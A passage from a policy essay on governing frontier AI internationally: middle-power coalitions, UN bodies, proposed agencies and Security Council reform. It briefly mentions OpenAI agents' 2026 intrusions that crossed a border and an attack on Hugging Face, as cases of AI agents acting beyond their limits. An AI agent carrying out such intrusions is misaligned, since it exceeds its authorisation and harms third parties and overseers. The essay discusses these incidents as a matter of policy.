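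Critics have called both texts weak. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said the September call had no real power, as Eriksen (2026) reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* for Norway's public broadcaster. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked any means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Both are right about enforcement, but a public promise to shut down a dangerous system gives a regulator or a court something to quote if the company breaks it.

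Britain has moved closer to the group without signing either text. On 12 November its AI minister and Norway's digitalisation minister agreed to explore closer cooperation between Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two would share testing methods and knowledge of the risks of advanced systems, and look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other.

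### What leverage do middle powers have?

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers must act together or stronger states will take advantage of them. Their best leverage over frontier AI is probably their right to set conditions for selling it in their markets.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. From August 2026 the Commission could fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

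How much a coalition can demand depends on what a developer would lose by leaving. Suppose a company earns $10 billion of its $50 billion annual revenue in the coalition's countries. It would accept independent tests that cost $200 million to keep that revenue, but it would leave rather than abandon its next model if it expected that to cost more than $10 billion. Market access is therefore a better tool for obtaining tests than for obtaining a pause.

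Companies have withheld products from markets before. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable, but it continued developing them. Restricting market access puts even less pressure on Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but Italians could still download the model.

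The American government can also retaliate on its companies' behalf. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology companies. A coalition that shared the losses from retaliation would be harder to intimidate than Canada was alone, but its members would have to agree to share them before they were threatened.

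Chips and data-centre sites would give a wider coalition limited leverage over the United States. Of the main chip suppliers, only the Netherlands signed the September call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed it, but two months later they joined the American declaration on protecting the AI supply chain, so they are unlikely to use that supply chain against Washington.

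Testing is a more promising contribution because middle powers can do some of it without permission. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore helped found an international network of government AI testing bodies with Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. Its members have run joint exercises to see whether they get the same results from the same model. China is not a member, but the network can still test Chinese open-weight models. Beijing would also find it harder to dismiss a finding by Kenyan, Singaporean and Canadian testers than one by British and American testers.

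Middle powers can also write a treaty without the great powers and hope it changes how the great powers behave. Canada and Norway did this with the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 states have joined. China, Russia and the United States stayed out, yet legal trade in the mines almost ceased. But Estonia and Latvia left in December 2025 and Finland in January 2026, because they felt threatened by Russia. Finland launched its call on AI eight months later, so its government knows how hard it is to stay in a treaty that a threatening neighbour hasn't joined.

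### Could a coalition force the two frontier states to stop?

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that needs no initial cooperation from the United States or China. Members would ban the most dangerous AI research at home and verify one another's compliance. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. A state suspected of pursuing superintelligence would face sanctions and eventually a complete embargo.

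The last steps are military. Members would recognise the most dangerous AI development as grounds for self-defence and promise to protect one another from retaliation. The proposal predicts that the pressure will grow as the coalition does, because each new member takes another market and set of suppliers away from those outside.

This plan is at least an attempt to solve the problem that voluntary declarations avoid. If superintelligence threatens everyone, states that cannot build it still have a reason to stop it, and waiting for the two frontier states to agree lets either one block measures that would protect everyone. An embargo would also cost the United States far more than the loss of one company's European sales.

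The 20 September signatories are a useful test of whether such a coalition could form. Eleven of them belong to NATO and rely on the United States for their defence, yet they would have to threaten it with an embargo and, as a last resort, with force. Without Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the signatories could not cut off the supply of chips. Against China, the coalition would have less trade in AI services to withhold, and the United States already imposes much of what it could threaten through export controls.

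Self-defence is also a difficult legal justification, because Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run is hard to describe as an attack. A state that bombed a data centre in Tennessee would be starting a war with the United States, a nuclear power, based on a forecast of harm.

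The economic part of the plan could still matter if American opinion changed. Foreign pressure helps most when a government already has domestic critics who want the same thing. The Financial Action Task Force's review, for example, helped in this way in the dispute over company ownership. A credible offer to apply the same limits everywhere would also weaken the argument that restraint merely hands the lead to a rival. But if the US government is determined to continue, middle powers have no peaceful way to make it accept limits.

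### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General selects them from an open call and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developing country. The members assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, with shorter thematic briefs as needed, but they may not tell governments what to do.

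The Assembly no longer had consensus when it appointed the panel's members. On 13 February 2026 it approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegation called the panel a significant overreach by the UN. Its vote did not change the list, which included two American and two Chinese experts.

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, the day of the Finnish–Norwegian call. The brief included an account of the July attack on Hugging Face and came 67 days after the company disclosed the attack, which is quick for a UN body but much too slow for an emergency. The panel also has no right to a developer's logs or unreleased models, so it depends on what companies choose to share. Asianet Newsable reports that Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes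 to engage with the panel.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting for all UN members, companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Kenya can speak there on the same terms as China, which it cannot do in the Council or the G20. But each meeting ends with a summary by the co-chairs instead of a negotiated decision, so it places no obligations on any country.

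The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI. This made them easier for governments to accept, but it leaves out military uses, where the Council most needs evidence. A cyberattack by an AI agent might look civilian until investigators found that a defence ministry had ordered it.

### What would a UN agency add?

Researchers had outlined most of the possible institutions by 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, describes four, each with a different task.

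| Proposed institution | Task | Older model | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | The UN's scientific panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help states adopt them, perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA, International Civil Aviation Organization | None, though the September signatories want one explored |
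| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | None on that scale |
| AI Safety Project | Bring leading researchers together with large amounts of compute | CERN | The network of testing bodies, in a small way |

Ho and colleagues saw that some of these tasks conflict. For example, a collaborative that spread advanced AI to poorer countries could also spread dangerous abilities. This is one reason not to give all of them to a single agency. Another is that countries want different things from such an agency. Germany may care most about loss of control, while Kenya may care more about access to useful systems.

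In 2024 an advisory body of 39 experts, appointed by Guterres, recommended the panel and the dialogue but not an agency. It thought a body with powers of verification and enforcement might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. The OpenAI agents' intrusions in 2026 have strengthened the case for such a body, since they happened outside the laboratory and crossed a border.

The Assembly could create an AI office by majority vote, as it created the UN Environment Programme in 1972. The office could collect data and publish standards, but it could not enter a laboratory without the host government's permission. Compulsory inspections would require a treaty, which would bind only the states that ratified it. American opposition would therefore matter far more for an inspectorate than it did for the panel.

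The comparison with the IAEA also fails because the agency's most thorough inspections apply to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Council's five permanent members, as recognised nuclear powers, accept inspections voluntarily and only at facilities they choose to offer. A similar system for AI would require inspections in Norway but let the United States decide whether to offer OpenAI's facilities.

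The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model. It bans chemical weapons for all 193 member states, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private chemical plants in China and the United States as well as in smaller countries. American companies helped design the rules and supported ratification. This shows that an industry full of trade secrets can be inspected even in the most powerful states. But a 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. An AI treaty would probably attract similar exceptions, which might block most inspections of models with military uses.

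Time is a further problem. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its Statute came into force in July 1957, a little over three and a half years later. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI compute would meanwhile multiply by:

3.3^3.64 ≈ 77

cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected to the September call, arguing that a global agreement would take years, during which companies would carry on undisturbed. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing AI and hacking laws now, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. This would be faster because it needs no new institution, and it could go ahead while states negotiate a treaty. But it leaves enforcement to the governments with power over the companies,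 so it would do little for South Africa if the United States chose not to prosecute.

### China's alternative

China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, and President Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn. Chinese officials emphasised shared development and help for countries with little AI capacity. This appeals to governments that hear a lot about distant catastrophes but want access to computing power. China can also point to its open-weight models, which those countries already use.

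Li left the membership and voting rules for later talks. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank suggests how China might arrange them. China proposed the bank in 2013 and opened it in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, France and Germany, despite American objections. China has about 26% of the votes, and major decisions need 75%, so it can block them. The bank has nevertheless lent on fairly conventional terms, and India has been its largest borrower.

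An AI organisation of this kind could train officials and spread useful systems. As a regulator, it would have the same weakness as an American-led alliance, because one of the two frontier states would write the rules and the other would stay out. Middle powers could sensibly join for the training without relying on it to set limits on AI. They might also gain if Washington and Beijing competed to help them, provided that neither demanded exclusive loyalty.

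### Evidence that a veto cannot suppress

The IAEA's Statute requires its Board to report a state's violations to the Security Council, which then decides what to do, so the agency was never meant to replace the Council. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and that December the Council unanimously imposed its first sanctions on the country. The agency's evidence gave the permanent members agreed facts to bargain over, though it did not persuade them by itself.

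The investigations into chemical weapons in Syria show why evidence should come from a source independent of the Council. In 2015 the Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify who was using the weapons. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the attackers itself. Russia could not veto this work, though it could still block the Council from punishing those responsible.

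States can also set up a substitute outside the UN. After Russia ended the expert panel on North Korean sanctions in 2024, eleven governments formed their own monitoring team, which published its first report in May 2025. The eleven were the United States and ten of its partners, so the report carried less weight in Beijing and Moscow than a UN panel's would have. A body open to all states has a practical advantage over a coalition in this respect.

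For AI, the scientific panel could prepare a short public brief after each serious incident. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promised early warnings under the Paris Call, could give the panel the relevant logs, and the testing bodies could repeat the experiments. If the panel found a danger to other countries, the Secretary-General could bring it to the Council under Article 99 of the Charter, which covers any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. No permanent member could veto a Council discussion of the brief. However, the companies could still withhold embarrassing records, and military systems would remain outside the panel's mandate unless the Assembly widened it.

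## Could the Council's permanent membership be changed to fit?

The Council's permanent membership could legally be changed, but all five permanent members would have to ratify the change, including any that stood to lose by it. The reforms that governments are discussing would not match permanent seats to AI capability, because the two frontier states already have seats and none of the countries asking for one builds frontier models. A larger Council would represent the world's people much better, and it might include more of the countries in the chip supply chain.

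### The amendment rule and the one enlargement

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter (*Chapter XVIII*), two thirds of the General Assembly's members, currently 129 of 193, must vote for an amendment. Two thirds of the UN's members must then ratify it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". No state has a veto in the Assembly, but a permanent member can block an amendment afterwards by not ratifying it. US ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

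Removing permanent members to match AI capability would therefore require Britain, France and Russia to ratify the loss of their own permanent seats. Adding members is easier, and the UN has done it once. On 17 December 1963 the Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to enlarge the Council from eleven seats to fifteen. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified the change, and it came into force on 31 August 1965, as the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* records.

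A permanent member that opposes a change in the Assembly may thus still accept it later. But the four new seats were elected, so the five permanent members gave up very little. Patrick points out in *UN Security Council Reform* that the UN has almost four times as many members as in 1945, and that the Council has not grown again.

### Three rival plans

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) observes that UN members disagree about whether reform should make the Council more capable or more representative. The three main plans also differ on who should benefit. The African and Uniting for Consensus totals in this table come from 2005 draft resolutions, and later versions differ.

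| Plan | Total seats | New permanent seats | Veto for new permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Four | 25 or 26 | Six | Not at first; review after 15 years |
| African common position | 26 | Six, two of them African | Yes, as long as the veto exists |
| Uniting for Consensus | 25 | None | Does not arise |

Brazil, Germany, India and Japan formed the Group of Four to support one another's claims to permanent seats. Their current model, as described in *Совет Безопасности после 1945 года*, an article on the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az, would add six permanent seats: two for Africa, two for the Asia-Pacific region, one for Latin America and the Caribbean, and one for the group of Western European and other states.

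Uniting for Consensus wants more elected seats, with longer or renewable terms, and no new permanent ones. Global Issues' *UN Charter* (2024) lists the group's twelve members, several of which are rivals of candidates for permanent seats: Pakistan of India, Italy of Germany, South Korea of Japan, and Argentina and Mexico of Brazil. Their argument is still serious. A Pakistani diplomat told the General Assembly in October 2026 that more permanent members and more vetoes would entrench inequality and increase the risk of paralysis, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis'* (2026). He also suggested that more elected members could check the veto. They could make a permanent member look more isolated, but its veto would still defeat the resolution.

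African governments object to the veto in principle, but they refuse to accept second-class permanent seats while others have it. Their plan would give eleven states a veto, as SPERI's *Reform of UN Security Council must look to a ‘Weak Veto’*, a post from a research institute at the University of Sheffield, notes. The same invented figures used earlier for France, Britain and Russia show what this might cost. If each new permanent member accepted 95% of the AI texts that the United States and China could both accept, the chance of a text surviving every other veto would fall from 0.63 to:

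0.63 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.46

Any 65 states can block an amendment in the Assembly by not voting for it, and Africa has 54. The Group of Four therefore needs substantial African support. It also needs the support of all five permanent members, who disagree about which countries to admit. Britain and France support all four candidates. In 2022 the United States backed permanent seats for Germany, India and Japan, and for countries in Africa and Latin America, but in 2024 it said that new African members should not have a veto. Russia supports Brazil and India but opposes more seats for American allies, and China firmly opposes a seat for Japan.

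In September 2026 the Group of Four's foreign ministers complained that UN negotiations on Council reform had produced nothing concrete in 18 years. They want to start negotiating over a written text, and The Tribune's *G4 countries call for immediate UNSC reform* reports that they also pointed out that the Charter does not require consensus. They are right about the Assembly vote, but ratification is harder because it requires all five permanent members, and Mint's *World leaders almost all agree on one thing* reports that the five show no interest in giving up power.

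### What the candidates would add

On the AI yardsticks, the candidates look like this:

- **Japan** had 1.4% of known AI cluster performance in Epoch AI's count for May 2025, and is a major chip-supply state.
- **Germany** has some part of the European Union's 4.8%. It has capable AI companies, such as the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, but none at the general-purpose frontier.
- **India** has less than 1.4% of known compute and no frontier model.
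- **Brazil** is also below 1.4% and has no frontier developer. In 2024 its government proposed an AI plan worth about $4 billion over four years.
- **Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa**, the countries most often mentioned for the African seats, are each below 1.4% too. None has a frontier developer.

Six new permanent members would hardly change the distribution of compute within the group. On Epoch's count, the current five are equivalent to at most 1.6 equal holders. Even if the eleven held everything in the count except Norway's share, and the nine besides the United States and China divided their part as evenly as the figures allow, the eleven would be equivalent to only 1.7. The frontier states would hold two of eleven permanent seats instead of two of five, so by that measure the mismatch would grow.

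Enlargement would, however, raise the permanent members' share of the world's population from about 25% to just over half if Brazil, Germany, India and Japan joined, with Egypt and Nigeria in the African seats. It is therefore a good answer to the complaint that most people have no permanent representative, but it would do little to address the complaint that most permanent members do not build frontier AI.

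### A simulation of reform

Trita Parsi and Zach Paikin work on the Better Order Project at the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint. In November 2026 they published an article in Foreign Policy based on an AI simulation of the reform plans. Parsi reports that under the Group of Four's model, the average time per resolution would rise from 28.5 to 42.1 days, and veto use would grow by more than 60% over the next five decades. The Uniting for Consensus model would reduce efficiency less but would leave Britain more privileged than India.

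Parsi's summary says only that AI made "complex simulations" possible, and it refers readers to a longer analysis on the project's website. The summary does not say which AI system produced the figures, what data it used, how the simulated states decided their votes or how much the results varied between runs. These details matter because if a language model played the diplomats, for example, its output would partly reflect what people have already written about Security Council reform.

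The figures would deserve caution even if they were fully described. The Council has never added a permanent seat, so a forecast of the effect of adding six can't be tested against a past case. Nobody knows enough about who will govern these countries over fifty years to justify a forecast to a tenth of a day. The 60% figure also depends on what happens after the Group of Four's 15-year review. If veto use stayed level until then, it would have to run about 86% above the present rate for the remaining 35 years to average a 60% rise over the whole period (60 × 50 ÷ 35 ≈ 86).

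Assumptions about behaviour can affect the results of a model like this more than anything else. In the simplest kind of voting model, each of the fifteen members votes yes or no at random, and only 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations (about 2.6%) pass a resolution. In reality, the Council rejects only about 5% of the resolutions put to it, according to Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a more democratic UN. A random model leaves out the fact that diplomats negotiate first and mostly hold a vote when they expect to win.

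There is also reason to be wary of the remedies that Parsi and Paikin draw from the simulation, because the project had chosen them before it had the results. The Quincy Institute (2024) had already proposed a Council of 23 with a class of semi-permanent members and a condition on casting vetoes. The simulation may still have confirmed that these were good ideas. Its general finding, that more vetoes mean more deadlock, is plausible even without a simulation.

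### Overriding a lone veto

Parsi and Paikin would require a state casting a veto to get one or two other Council members to vote against the resolution too. Otherwise, the General Assembly could overturn the veto by a two-thirds majority. The Egyptian news site El-Balad, summarising the Foreign Policy article, reports that in a simulation, veto use fell by up to 40%, even before the Assembly overturned anything, and the average time per resolution fell to 21 days. Whatever the true percentage, a member that expected to stand alone would have a reason to compromise early.

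For frontier AI, the override would help most when Russia alone opposed a text that Washington and Beijing accepted. If the invented figures are used and refusals are assumed to be independent, the chance that at most one of France, Britain and Russia objects is 0.97, compared with 0.63 that none does. The 0.97 is an upper limit on what the override could achieve, because Russia might find an elected member to vote with it, or the Assembly might fall short of two thirds.

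The override rule would do much less about an American veto. The United States might persuade Britain or another ally to join it, and then the Assembly could not override the veto. If the United States vetoed alone, the result could depend on how the rule defined two thirds. The Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI with 117 votes, which was far more than two thirds of those cast but twelve short of two thirds of all members. Even a successful override would not make the United States comply.

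The override would itself need an amendment under Article 108. Parsi argues that the five would accept reform if the Council came close to collapse, because they would lose most from its irrelevance. Perhaps they would, but the United States and China can instead work outside the Council, as they have begun to do with their own AI dialogue.

The plan's other half is the semi-permanent class. Parsi's *Why Germany should drop its quest for a Permanent UNSC seat* gives an example in which 15 elected countries take turns, five at a time, each serving two separate four-year terms. Germany might be a candidate, though it failed to win even a two-year seat in 2026, which Parsi attributes largely to its support for Israel's war in Gaza. Four years would give a country more time than two to build expertise on AI. But in this example a single election would fix the pool for 24 years (15 × 2 × 4 ÷ 5),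 during which the ranking of AI powers could change many times.

El-Balad reports a 78% chance of adoption if a strong group of small and developing states took up the proposal. This is the least believable number in the exercise, because adoption would depend on decisions that the five permanent members have shown no sign of making.

Pekingnology's *How to Fix the Security Council*, by the Chinese policy scholar Wang Huiyao, proposes changing the Council's membership and allowing a veto to be overridden. Every G20 member would get a seat, and the 16 new members could join the other four permanent members to defeat a lone veto. This would bring in Japan and South Korea, two of the main chip-supply states. It would also abolish the ten elected seats, so Kenya and the Netherlands could not serve in their own right.

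### Changes without an amendment

The permanent members could promise not to use the veto in certain cases. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the five jointly give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and a separate code of conduct asks all states not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end such crimes. Britain and France support the code, but China, Russia and the United States do not. A similar promise for AI might cover duties to report incidents. If only Britain and France made such a promise, little would change, because they are already the least likely to object.

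The General Assembly's debates after vetoes have not changed this. Geo News reports that by late October 2026 the Assembly had met 21 times under its rule for discussing each veto. In *Untied Nations*, Chesterman (2025) finds that the permanent members' entrenched position hinders even modest changes to the Council's working methods.

The Assembly has more freedom in choosing the ten elected members. Without amending the Charter, it could more often elect states that supply chips or test models, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Singapore. This would bring useful knowledge to the Council and give those states a vote on measures that affect them. But regional groups usually agree on their candidates in advance, and few states would give up a turn to one with more AI expertise.

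Membership could be fitted to the problem more easily in a subsidiary body. Article 29 of the Charter lets the Council create such bodies, and their members need not be the same as the Council's. In 2005 the Council and the Assembly jointly set up the Peacebuilding Commission, which advises on countries recovering from war. Seven of its 31 members come from the Council, including the permanent members, and others qualify as some of the largest providers of money or troops. An AI commission could likewise reserve places for chip suppliers, states with testing institutes and countries that had suffered serious incidents, and let developers speak without a vote.

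Such a commission could collect incident reports, compare test results and prepare common definitions before an emergency. The Peacebuilding Commission works by consensus and can only give advice. An AI version would probably have the same limits, so the United States could join without accepting binding rules, though it might still object to the body on principle.

It is not entirely clear whether a permanent member could veto the creation of a subsidiary body. In September 1959 the Council voted by ten to one to send a four-member subcommittee to investigate fighting in Laos. The Soviet Union voted against and called the decision illegal, but the president ruled that the vote was procedural and so not subject to veto, and the subcommittee went ahead. The Council has generally avoided doing this again, and the Center on International Cooperation assumes that a dedicated AI body would need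 agreement among the five permanent members. Nine members could try the same approach to create a body that only gathered facts, but without American and Chinese cooperation it would have no access to unreleased models or developers' logs.
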